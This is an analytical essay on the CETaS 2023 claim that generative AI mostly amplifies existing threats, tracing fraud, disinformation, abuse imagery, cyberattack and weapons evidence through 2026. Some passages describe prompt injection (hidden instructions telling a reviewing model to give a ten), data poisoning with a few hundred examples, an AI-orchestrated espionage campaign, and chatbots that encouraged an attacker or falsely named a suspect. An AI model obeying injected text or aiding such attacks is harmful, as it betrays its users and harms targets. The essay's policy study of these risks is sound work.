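# The CETaS claim that generative AI mainly amplifies existing security threats

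## What did the CETaS report say, and on what evidence?

Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. It reached a mass public through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, and within a year governments were asking how it would affect national security. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, addressed this question in *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*. In that report, Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) argued that in most cases the technology enlarges existing threats, such as fraud and disinformation, and does not create new ones. This effect is usually called amplification, meaning an increase in the speed, scale, quality or availability of a harm that people could already cause.

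The Alan Turing Institute set up CETaS in June 2022 to inform UK security policy, as the trade association techUK announced in *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022). The report has five authors. Ardi Janjeva was a research associate at CETaS. Alexander Harris and Sarah Mercer worked in the institute's defence and security programme, which also supported the research. Alexander Kasprzyk is a pure mathematician at the University of Nottingham, and Anna Gausen was a doctoral student at Imperial College London who had worked on disinformation. A disclaimer attributes all views to these five and not necessarily to the institute, so it is a mistake to quote the claim as the institute's position.

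CETaS published the report on 15 December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release and six weeks after the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Most of its 84 pages deal with other matters, including how intelligence analysts might use generative AI and how governments might regulate it. One of the report's four research questions is about the risks generative AI presents, but none is about whether those risks are new.

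### The central passage

The claim takes up one short paragraph of the executive summary. The paragraph first divides security risks into those where generative AI augments a danger that society already had and those that are "completely novel". Because of the word "completely", a threat that is new in one respect and old in others has no obvious place in this scheme, and the report gives no test for classifying it.

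Janjeva and colleagues write that generative AI amplifies existing threats "in most cases". They seem to be counting kinds of threat without weighting them by how much damage each could do. The phrase also allows for exceptions, which their paragraph does not list.

The sentence's three examples are disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse material. All three clearly existed before 2022, which makes them easy cases for the claim. The sentence omits cyberattacks and weapons, which the report also covers and where it is harder to say whether the threat is new.

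According to the report, generative AI increases the speed and scale of the three kinds of threat, so that they may harm a larger share of the population than before. This is a warning as well as a claim that the threats already existed. The emphasis is plainer in the abstract, where Janjeva and colleagues report the risk that generative AI "could significantly amplify" digital, physical and political dangers and do not mention novelty.

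According to the CETaS report, seeing generative AI as mainly an amplifier of existing threats should "dampen unwarranted hysteria" about their supposedly "unprecedented" nature and let officials concentrate on the areas where the technology makes the most difference. "Hysteria" is a strong word, and the report cites no instance of it. The criticism is aimed at alarm about the threats' newness, and is compatible with thinking the threats large. Elsewhere, the report does call the technology itself a "step-change" in what AI makes possible, because users can put it to purposes that its makers never conceived of.

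The authors are more hesitant at the start of chapter 2, where the detailed assessment begins. They present the choice between old and new risks as a question that "some" people have asked, and call it useful "in one sense", for working out a timeline of risks. They then object that in political disinformation the gain in speed and scale exposes more of the population than before, citing a single interview with an industry representative on 25 July 2023. In the executive summary, scale explains why the threats are old ones made bigger, but in chapter 2 it is a reason to doubt that sorting threats into old and new captures what matters. The chapter does not repeat the phrase "in most cases". The closest it comes is a remark that generative AI amplifies existing risks "in many cases", which applies only to cybersecurity. The general claim is therefore the authors' own summary, and its support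 has to come from their verdicts on particular threats.

### The verdicts, threat by threat

Chapter 2 covers seven threats under three headings taken from a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI: political, digital and physical security.

| Threat | What generative AI adds | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Political disinformation | Masses of content, tailored to its audience, in text, audio and video | It helps with production more than distribution |
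| Surveillance and geopolitical fragmentation | Tools for authoritarian states to enforce one version of history | The authors name few limits |
| Cyberattack | Less skilled people can try out techniques and refine them | Attackers still have to correct the code that models write |
| Fraud | Better scams, and more of them | Doubt about how well cloned voices survive scrutiny |
| Child sexual abuse material | More images, harder to tell from real photographs | Model safeguards, which are uneven across languages |
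| Weapon instruction | Easier access to public but hard-to-find information | A large practical gap between information and a working weapon |
| Radicalisation and terrorism | Propaganda, and chatbots that are always available | Radicalisation mostly starts with a trusted person |

Disinformation came up in the interviews more often than any other risk, but several interviewees who raised it doubted that AI would change much. One government interviewee said that a state running a campaign does not need generative AI, which "does not actually help you with the hard parts", meaning the infrastructure for spreading material and getting it into the right places. Propagandists also tend to push a small set of fixed stories, so they gain little from AI's ability to invent new ones, though they do benefit from its ability to produce endless material for the old ones. The people who shut such campaigns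 down usually look at how accounts behave, which better writing does not necessarily disguise. On the other side, Janjeva and colleagues cite AI-generated voices of politicians that circulated before Slovakia's election in September 2023, and a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, that spread on the first day of his party's conference. These cases show that AI fakes have been used, but not whether they changed anyone's vote, and some interviewees warned that robust data on that point were lacking.

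The clearest consensus was about fraud. Fraudsters had traditionally sacrificed quality for quantity, sending crude messages to very large numbers of people and accepting that few would respond. Generative AI weakens that trade-off because it can write many polished messages, each tailored to one victim. The report also said that AI agents, systems that take a series of actions with little human direction, might soon automate whole fraud attempts. To see how close this was, the researchers tried llm_osint, a freely available program that searches the web, compiles a dossier on a named person and answers questions about them. When they asked it for a phishing email to Alan Turing, it wrote a courteous request for his methods against the Enigma cipher. The email implausibly offered Charles Babbage, who died in 1871, as a referee, but the researchers had needed no coding skill to produce it.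 Interviewees disagreed about voice cloning. Some thought the technical problem was effectively solved. Another said it depended on who the voice had to convince, since a distressed relative on the telephone is much easier to fool than someone examining the recording forensically.

The CETaS report describes AI-generated child sexual abuse material as a high-risk growth area. Researchers had found offenders on known forums exchanging advice on how to get round models' safeguards. Much of the discussion concerns police investigators, who may spend scarce time looking for a child whom nobody has physically abused, and miss one who is in danger, if they cannot tell a synthetic image from a photograph. Interviewees also stressed that the synthetic images are themselves illegal and that easy access to them makes the behaviour seem normal.

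In discussing weapons, Janjeva and colleagues respond to an experiment in which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four candidate pathogens and given guidance on obtaining them. Janjeva and colleagues answer that a novice may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer, and that even a correct answer leaves a "significant technical leap" to specialised, hands-on laboratory work. They contrast this with fraud, where a phishing email requires little beyond a command of language, which a language model has. One of their interviewees worried that laboratories where software can operate equipment through the internet could offer a way around the need for hands-on work. The experiment had no comparison group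 using an ordinary search engine, so it could not measure how much the chatbots added.

The CETaS report's evidence supports its conclusion least well on radicalisation. The report found early experiments by extremists, such as posters from outlets sympathetic to al-Qaeda, but little sign of wide adoption. It concluded that generative AI was more immediately useful for glorifying a cause than for recruiting people to it, because radicalisation mostly begins with a trusted contact and draws on empathy and humour. Yet it also describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after exchanging more than 5,000 messages with a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. The chatbot had encouraged him. This is one case, and nobody can say what he would have done without the app, but it suggests that for some people a chatbot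 can act as the trusted contact.

The report's main reservation is in its discussion of cyberattack. The authors were fairly confident that generative AI would help less skilled attackers experiment and improve. They were "less certain" whether it would enable wholly new types of attack, previously unknown even to the best attackers and extremely difficult to defend against. If it did, they wrote, this would be the most significant longer-term concern for national security. They cite no source for this judgement, so it is presumably their own. Because the headline claim applies only "in most cases", a reader could accept it and still worry most about this possible exception.

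### Harm that nobody intends

All seven threats involve someone who means to do harm. Janjeva and colleagues call these malicious risks and contrast them with incidental risks, which come from error, excessive trust or unsuitable use. The main incidental risk is "improper AI adoption", in which organisations or individuals acquire and use AI systems in misguided ways, often for fear of being left behind. Many interviewees thought incidental risks were a greater threat than hostile states or lone attackers. One interviewee with developer experience expected the most catastrophic long-term risks to come from accidents.

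The examples are milder than that forecast. They include mushroom-foraging guides on Amazon, apparently written by ChatGPT, that misidentified which species were deadly, and companies that replace programmers with AI-generated code that managers no longer understand. The most detailed example, the Post Office scandal, does not involve AI. Prosecutors relied mainly on data from a faulty computer system, Horizon, to bring cases against more than 700 British postmasters over 14 years. The scandal is only an analogy for generative AI, though a fair one for what happens when an institution will not question its software.

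It is unclear whether the amplification claim was meant to cover harms that no person intends. Its three examples all involve a culprit, and the CETaS report does not discuss whether a power-station operator misled by a chatbot, for example, would be facing an old risk or a new one. The report also says little about loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. It warns that agents might deliver "unpredictable or misaligned outcomes", but treats this mainly as a reliability problem in intelligence work that human oversight should manage.

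### Fifty participants and two software trials

Between June and September 2023, the team interviewed or held focus groups with 50 people (the executive summary gives "more than 50") from universities, civil society, government and industry. The team chose participants for their knowledge of the subject (purposive sampling) and found more through existing participants (snowball sampling). Each interview followed a consistent line of questions but left room to discuss the participant's speciality. Participants spoke anonymously and in a personal capacity. The researchers then sorted their notes into themes.

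The report also drew on a workshop, a literature review and two technical case studies. The workshop, a half-day, invitation-only event on language models and terrorism that CETaS held in October 2023, supplied much of the material on radicalisation. The first case study was the trial of llm_osint. The second came from an existing project, a simulated village whose inhabitants ran on OpenAI's models. The inhabitants kept plausible daily timetables, but their conversation was unrealistically cheerful, and one of them treated working in the library and eating lunch in the café as things it could do at the same time. Neither case study measured what a fraudster or an analyst could have done without the software.

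These interviews are reasonable evidence of what well-placed people thought in the summer of 2023, and why, but much weaker evidence of how many experts held each view. The report uses "many interviewees" and "most interviewees" without giving figures, and finding interviewees through personal connections can make one circle's assumptions look like general agreement. The report also relies heavily on some interviewees. Footnotes to a government representative interviewed on 18 August 2023 support passages on disinformation, Chinese censorship, fraud, abuse imagery, radicalisation and the mushroom books. These footnotes may refer to several people interviewed on the same day, but the anonymity makes it impossible to tell.

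The method also could not produce rates of harm. The interviews ended ten months after ChatGPT's release, and the team did not set out to count scams or intrusions before and after it. The report called for the Home Office and counter-terrorism police to commission a more rigorous evidence base on terrorist uses. It also called for a working group to develop proper measures of voice mimicry, because much of the evidence in the media was anecdotal. It acknowledged that the team had no dedicated legal expertise. Most interviewees thought the evidence was too thin to compare hostile states with lone actors confidently. The broader statement about old and new threats rests on the same interviews and reading, and it has no probability or time horizon attached, so it makes more sense as an expert judgement about 2023 than as a forecast.

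### The government's earlier version

British officials had reached almost the same conclusion seven weeks before CETaS published. In the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, they judged generative AI "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones". The government released it with two other papers on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, and it drew in part on intelligence assessments, according to the accompanying press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

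The summary of the government's version limits the judgement to 2025, and the main text limits it to "the next 18 months", a period that ended in April 2025. Officials said they kept the horizon short because the technology was moving quickly and nobody agreed on how to measure or compare models. They also excluded military uses.

Officials also judged that further threats they had not anticipated would "almost certainly" emerge, which on the document's own scale means a probability of 95 to 100 per cent. The statement about amplification is only a comparison, with no figure attached. Officials were just as sure that generative AI would let less sophisticated attackers carry out "previously unattainable attacks", which is in some tension with the idea that old threats will merely grow. They also thought that building AI into critical systems would create new points of attack.

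Like CETaS, the UK Government worried about overreaction. It thought "disproportionate public anxiety" might stop people adopting a useful technology. But Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that the reports gave "a stark warning", though he added that people did not need to lose sleep over losing control of AI at that point. One companion paper covered loss of control and another set out scenarios to 2030, so the claim that generative AI mainly amplifies existing threats was only part of the government's view.

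The agreement between the two documents adds less support than two independent findings would, because CETaS had interviewed government representatives that summer, and both groups may well have heard the same arguments from some of the same people. The bigger difference between the documents is in the period their claims cover. Janjeva and colleagues set no end date for their general claim and limit only their more detailed claims to the present. For example, they call the tools "currently" too unreliable for the highest-stakes work, and doubt that "the current generation" of models could reproduce the human side of radicalisation.

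## When does an amplified threat become a new one?

Whether a case supports the claim that generative AI mainly amplifies existing threats can depend on how the case is described. An AI-written scam email can accurately be described as fraud, which is an old threat, or as a fluent, personal letter in Hungarian from a criminal who speaks no Hungarian, which looks newer.

### The category that CETaS left out

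CETaS took its three headings for security threats from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018). That report also sorts AI's effects on threats by novelty, using three categories where CETaS uses two. AI can expand existing threats, introduce new ones, or change the typical character of threats.

Existing threats expand because AI is cheap to run and easy to copy. More people can carry out a given attack, do it more often, and target victims who were previously not worth the effort. Brundage and colleagues thought people might also be more willing to attack when they felt anonymous and distant from the victim.

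New threats arise either because AI systems can do things that people cannot, such as steering every drone in a swarm at once, or because they have weaknesses that people don't. Changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign might make a self-driving car misread it, and if many vehicles run on the same model, the same trick could make them all fail together.

The third category is a change in what an ordinary attack looks like. Brundage and colleagues expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. They expected this partly because they thought AI would ease the trade-off between the quality and quantity of attacks, the same change CETaS later described in fraud.

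The CETaS account of fraud therefore describes a change in the threat's character, but with only two categories available, the executive summary puts fraud among the old threats. This hides a shift in the mix of attacks, which matters because organisations prepare for a particular mix. A bank that tells its customers to look out for spelling mistakes, for example, has prepared for generic phishing. That advice stops working if tailored messages, which have existed for years, become common.

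The two schemes also classify some cases differently. Brundage and colleagues list voice imitation as a new threat, because most people cannot mimic a voice realistically. CETaS counts fraud as an amplified threat, although its chapter on fraud says better voice cloning could open "a new threat vector".

### A scam with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, a gang sends 10,000 scam messages and 0.1 per cent succeed, so there are 10 victims. The gang then uses a language model to send 1,000,000 messages, and because they are better written, 0.3 per cent succeed, so there are 3,000 victims. The crime and the law against it are the same, but there are 300 times as many victims and, if each victim loses the same amount, 300 times as much harm.

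Now suppose that the local fraud unit can handle 500 cases. The original scam took up 2 per cent of that capacity. The new one leaves 2,500 victims, five out of every six, with no investigation. Better writing alone would have produced 30 victims, which the unit could have handled, but the extra volume alone would have produced 1,000, twice its capacity. At the higher success rate, the unit reaches its limit after about 167,000 messages. From then on, each further victim goes without help and the gang's chance of arrest probably falls, even though the scam itself has not changed.

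In a later CETaS report, *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities*, Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast "inflection points" at which generative AI could significantly increase the risk to society. They considered whether malicious actors were ready to use the technology as well as what it could do.

### Five meanings of "new"

A threat can be new in at least five respects:

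- **Method:** nobody could have used the technique before.
- **Attacker:** AI opens the attack to people who lacked the skill or money for it. The UK Government expected this of less sophisticated attackers. Brundage and colleagues file the same effect under expansion.
- **Target:** the thing under attack did not previously exist, or was not worth attacking.
- **Source:** the harm occurs without any human intending it.
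- **Consequence:** the damage exceeds what existing defences can absorb.

| Case | Method | Attacker | Target | Source | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored scams in bulk | Old | New, where skill or language was the barrier | More people, same kind | Old | New once cases exceed capacity |
| A relative's cloned voice | New | New | Old | Old | Unclear |
| Hidden instructions to an AI assistant | New | Mostly old | New | Old | Depends on what the assistant can do |
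| An assistant that wrongly deletes its user's email | No attack | None | Old | Arguably new | Usually small |

Each of the four cases in the table is new in at least one of the five respects, but none is new in all of them. If a threat has to be "completely novel" to count as new, as the CETaS wording suggests, then almost no threat does, and the amplification claim is close to true by definition. If being new in one respect is enough, the claim fails for all four cases.

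The test of source is the most disputable. Machines have always hurt people without anyone intending it, and the Post Office's Horizon system did so without any AI. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) separates safety problems, where nobody involved is malicious, from security problems, where somebody is. In an AI agent, the model still only produces text, but a surrounding program runs some of that text as commands. The same unreliability that gives a chatbot's user a false sentence can therefore make an agent's user lose a mailbox. On this account, agents give a familiar fault a new reach. The 2018 scheme by Brundage and colleagues does not help here because it excludes unintended harm.

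### Attacks that need an AI system to exist

Two of the cases in the CETaS report are hard to call old, and one of them is prompt injection. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is supposed to work on as a single stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in the material. In Rescorla's example, a user asks a model to rate a research paper out of ten, and the paper contains an instruction to always give it a ten. In 2025 a researcher found hidden prompts of this sort, including instructions to write positive reviews, in 18 papers on a preprint site. The attack can do more harm if the model can act as well as write. Janjeva and colleagues describe a financial system that ignores its earlier instructions and pays large sums into another account. According to Rescorla, nobody knows of a robust defence, and there may not be one for language models as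 they are currently built.

The other case is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the data that a model learns from. Janjeva and colleagues cite an experiment in which as few as 100 examples could make a model consistently treat a chosen phrase as negative. A later attack on pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, needed only 250. Defenders can easily miss so few examples because nobody can check everything in a modern training set.

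Neither attack was possible before there were AI systems to target. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues listed data poisoning among vulnerabilities distinct from those of ordinary software. CETaS discusses both attacks immediately after its remark about amplified cybersecurity risks, but does not say whether they are exceptions to it.

For a defender, whether the old remedy still works is a better test of novelty than whether the attack has a precedent. Attackers who use prompt injection want the usual things, such as money and secrets, and their method resembles one from decades ago, when attackers began slipping commands into database queries. Both attacks exploit a confusion between instructions and data. Programmers can prevent the database attack by passing commands and data separately, but language models have no reliable way of doing that.

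### Jaswant Singh Chail

The case of Chail, the Windsor Castle intruder, is difficult for a different reason, which is how heavily he used a chatbot. He joined the chatbot app Replika on 2 December 2021 and police arrested him on Christmas Day, so the 5,000 messages reported in the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* average more than 200 a day.

The dates count against the idea that a chatbot radicalised Chail. Mr Justice Hilliard found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen earlier in 2021 (*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, 2023). Chail bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika.

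The chatbot also sent Chail conflicting messages. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could. But on 11 December it had told him that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted that he abandoned the plan in the castle grounds because he remembered this. Two of the psychiatrists in the case disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, but both thought the chatbot might have encouraged him or strengthened his intentions. Chail also told doctors that he had been encouraged by figures he had seen and heard since childhood, long before he used the app.

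This was an old crime in its method, target and consequence, and the attacker already had a plan and a weapon. The only part that looks new is that some of the encouragement came from software and no person wrote it. "Amplification" does not fit well either, because nobody can say whether the app made the attack more likely or helped to end it.

### Marginal risk

Sorting threats into kinds tells an official little about where to put money. For that the useful question is how much harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, which is its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way of assessing it in six steps. They were writing about open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but the steps suit generative AI in general:

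1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without the technology.
3. Establish what already defends against it, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that the technology adds to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

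Faked sexual images of real people long predate generative AI. People made them with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had used cruder techniques to produce more than 100,000 such images of women. Kapoor and colleagues still found considerable marginal risk, because users can tune an open model to depict a particular person, non-experts can then use it, and many such models run on a phone or laptop. They found low marginal risk in the automated search for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. Both would count as old in a split between old and new threats, even though their marginal risks differ.

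The second verdict has not held up well. Kapoor and colleagues stated the assumption behind it, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By July 2026 Rescorla judged that the use of AI to find and exploit flaws favoured attackers and might do so for some time. Readers can see which assumption failed because it was stated, whereas the CETaS claim comes with no list of assumptions to check.

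Marginal risk is also harder to measure than to define. Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. The choice of baseline also matters. If every new model adds 10 per cent to some harm compared with the previous model, each release looks minor, but after ten releases the harm is about 2.6 times its original level. The six steps cover only kinds of deliberate misuse that somebody has already thought of. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they do not account for "unknown unknowns", and they set aside scenarios in which AI takes over.

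### What the two-way split is good for

The best argument for sorting threats into old and new is that officials probably already have a law against an old threat and an agency responsible for it. Prosecutors charged Chail under Acts of 1842, 1861 and 1953, and the charges did not depend on what part a chatbot had played. An email scam is still fraud if a machine drafts the email, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that phishing filters can catch messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Officials who know this can act without waiting for Parliament to pass an AI law. Sorting threats this way amounts to a rough answer to the second and third of the six steps.

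A defence can apply to an amplified threat and still fail to stop it, so it is dangerous to assume that existing defences will work. Rescorla explains that software for detecting child sexual abuse material typically compares each image with a database of known ones. A newly generated image may be just as illegal as a photograph, but it will not be in the database. The law can have gaps too. Janjeva and colleagues wanted more clarity on whether a model trained on abuse images is illegal, and on the legal position of people who share one. They compared this to 3D-printed guns. New South Wales already banned possession of the weapons, but in 2015 it had to create a separate offence for possessing the digital designs.

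## Has the claim held up since 2023?

The claim has held up best on fraud, child sexual abuse material and disinformation, the three examples CETaS gave in 2023. In each, people have mostly used generative AI to do more of what they already did.

### Fraud and abuse imagery

CETaS returned to criminal uses of AI in March 2025 with *AI and Serious Online Crime*, a study with Lancaster University. Burton (2025) judged that criminals were still at an early stage of using AI, but that AI-enabled crime was accelerating substantially, particularly in financial crime, abuse imagery, phishing and romance scams. AI let criminal groups automate their work, increase its volume and "augment existing online crime types", which is close to the 2023 wording. According to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, the findings came from four months of interviews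 and consultation, so they are better evidence of how criminals use AI than of how much harm it adds. Burton's main proposal was a taskforce in the National Crime Agency to collate police data on criminals' use of AI, which suggests that nobody was already doing this.

Without that data, most figures for fraud come from single cases. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* describes a CETaS workshop that same month on such cases. They included fraudsters who impersonated people on video to obtain bank transfers, and chatbots that handled several romance-scam victims at once in different languages. Some cases involved losses of tens of millions of pounds.

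The data on abuse imagery are better. The Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that traces such material and works to remove it, identified 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The crime predates generative AI, and the number of AI-generated videos identified rose more than 260-fold in a year.

### Disinformation

By May 2024, CETaS had found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023. TechInformed reported that CETaS found no clear evidence that results had differed significantly from the polls. According to Europarabct, CETaS counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in that summer's UK election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. Sam Stockwell, the CETaS researcher who wrote much of this work, put AI's share of disinformation in the European elections at only 4 to 5 per cent in an interview in Poland Insight's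 *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*.

The comparison with polls is a weak test. Polls often miss by a few points, so a small effect in a close race would not show up. If a fake changed people's minds before pollsters questioned them, the polls would already include its effect. Stockwell gave Parliament a more persuasive explanation in January 2025, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*. Misleading AI content was scarce compared with, for example, false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) also found that AI disinformation was rarer and less effective than was widely expected.

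CETaS warned about overreaction in 2023 but gave no example. Stockwell's evidence includes one. A candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited, a rumour spread that he did not exist, and he received online abuse. But the same election also produced deepfake pornography of female politicians, a harm that comparing votes with polls could not detect.

In a February 2026 report, CETaS turned from elections to crises such as riots and terrorist attacks. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reported that its researchers interviewed 25 experts, ran a simulated incident and identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI information threats had played a role. The researchers give no total number of crises for comparison. In one case, after the Bondi Beach attack of December 2025, a pro-Kremlin network shared a deepfake image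 that appeared to show a survivor faking his injuries, and it drew more than 10 million views.

Stockwell (2026) wrote in *Riot Starter* that "deepfakes are nothing new", but added that people were now trying them in more settings. Some of his other examples fit the amplification claim less well. After the shooting of Charlie Kirk in the United States, the chatbot Grok named an unconnected person as the confirmed perpetrator. Nobody seems to have set out to frame that person, so the source of the error is arguably new.

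The 2023 view that AI helps propagandists produce content more than distribute it also looks weaker. Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt*, which covers operations against elections in Bangladesh, Colombia and Tibet, found that the operators also used AI to distribute content and to coordinate posting by large numbers of fake accounts.

### Has CETaS kept the line?

CETaS has continued to describe generative AI as an amplifier of particular threats, but its later work focuses on when and how the threats might change. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (Mercer and Watson, June 2024) repeated the 2023 description of generative AI as an "amplifier of pre-existing cybersecurity risks". The following month, Janjeva and colleagues published a paper on "inflection points" that covered malicious code, radicalisation, and weapon instruction and attack planning. These were not among the three examples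 given in 2023, but they are the areas where CETaS had found the most uncertainty about what AI would add. The paper refines the 2023 claim without contradicting it, because looking for inflection points assumes that AI may amplify threats suddenly rather than gradually.

By November 2025 the language had shifted further. In *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, Stockwell (2025) wrote of "new threat vectors" in that year's elections. Most of them, such as financial scams and attempts to reduce turnout, are old kinds of harm, but poisoning the data that chatbots draw on is less clearly an old one.

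### Cyberattack, from 2024 to 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024. It judged that the threat to 2025 would come from "evolution and enhancement" of existing techniques. It expected AI to make novices significantly better, from a low base, at phishing and other ways of tricking people, but not at moving through a network once they were inside. More advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, and would probably be open only to attackers with expertise, money and good training data. The NCSC assumed there would be no breakthrough in transformative AI, and said this assumption needed regular review. The assessment did not cover attacks on AI systems themselves.

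Mercer and Watson then concluded that generative AI could not, on its own, write new malware that exploited unknown flaws and evaded the best defences. Detections of novel malware had not noticeably increased since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In one experiment, agents running on GPT-4 had exploited 87 per cent of the flaws they were given, working from published descriptions. But the agents could search the web, and a later check found that exploits for 11 of the flaws were already public, so the agents may have looked them up.

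In May 2025 the NCSC extended its forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors". But it also called AI systems an "additional threat vector" that attackers will almost certainly exploit, by means including prompt injection. The two statements are consistent if the first is about AI as the attacker's tool and the second about AI as the target. The NCSC also thought it unlikely (a probability of roughly 25 to 35 per cent on the government's scale) that anyone would fully automate an advanced attack from start to finish by 2027. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), published the same spring, gives more weight to automation as a new kind of threat, listing "novel risks from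 autonomous systems" separately from increases in speed and scale.

Six months later, a case came close to full automation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described it in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work.

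The campaign's methods and kinds of target were not new. It relied mainly on widely available security-testing tools, and the state-backed group behind it could presumably have done the work by hand. The main change was in how much of the work people had to do. If they do only 10 to 20 per cent of it, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, which could have new consequences if defenders cannot keep up. This campaign did not get that far, because so few of its break-ins succeeded. The NCSC's forecast also held, though narrowly, because people still chose the targets and made the main decisions.

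During 2026 officials became much more alarmed about the size of the change. In April New Zealand's NCSC wrote in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) that the most advanced models had shown they could find software flaws. Two years earlier, Mercer and Watson had thought models could not do this. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, said in a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury that these models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and at lower cost. The statement still said this would "amplify cyber threats". In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They warned of greater sophistication as well as speed and scale, and said they expected the transformation within months rather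 than years.

In October two critical flaws became public in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026), and PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October. Word had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that many people feared attackers with AI would act before websites could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Within five days of the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

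The PHP case fits the amplifier description well. Hidden flaws in web software are an old problem, and patching them still worked. AI helped the defenders first, by finding the flaws. If anything was new, it was the consequences, because so many organisations had to respond at once and feared they had very little time.

The NCSC took the same view in its annual review that November. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. The NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August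 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*), down from 204 the year before, although such totals depend on what victims report and how officials classify it. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts.

The wording of the official judgement has therefore barely changed since January 2024, while the threat it describes has grown from better phishing emails to a possible wave of attacks on national infrastructure. On 1 December the NCSC published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

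### Has anyone found an unknown type of attack?

The 2023 report's main reservation was that generative AI might enable types of attack previously unknown even to the best attackers. No such attack appears in the NCSC assessments described above, in Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign or in the reporting on PHP. The PHP flaws were unknown until the audits, but attackers have exploited unknown flaws for decades, so exploiting these would not be a new type of attack. Vendors can usually fix such flaws.

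The closest candidate for an exception is malware that uses a language model while it runs. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence team reported that Russian military hackers had used such a program against Ukraine. It used a model to write its commands, whereas ordinary malware carries them prewritten. The method is new, but experts had expected it. More than a year earlier, Mercer and Watson had described malware that could write its own payloads for the systems it encountered and adapt to avoid detection.

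The lack of a documented case is only moderate evidence that none exists. Intelligence agencies keep their best techniques secret, and victims may not understand how an attacker got in. Investigators also tend to sort incidents into existing categories, so they could easily misclassify an unfamiliar attack.

### Practical skill in biology

In 2023 CETaS argued that information from a chatbot would leave a novice far short of the practical skill needed to make a weapon. Researchers have since tested parts of this argument in studies that used comparison groups.

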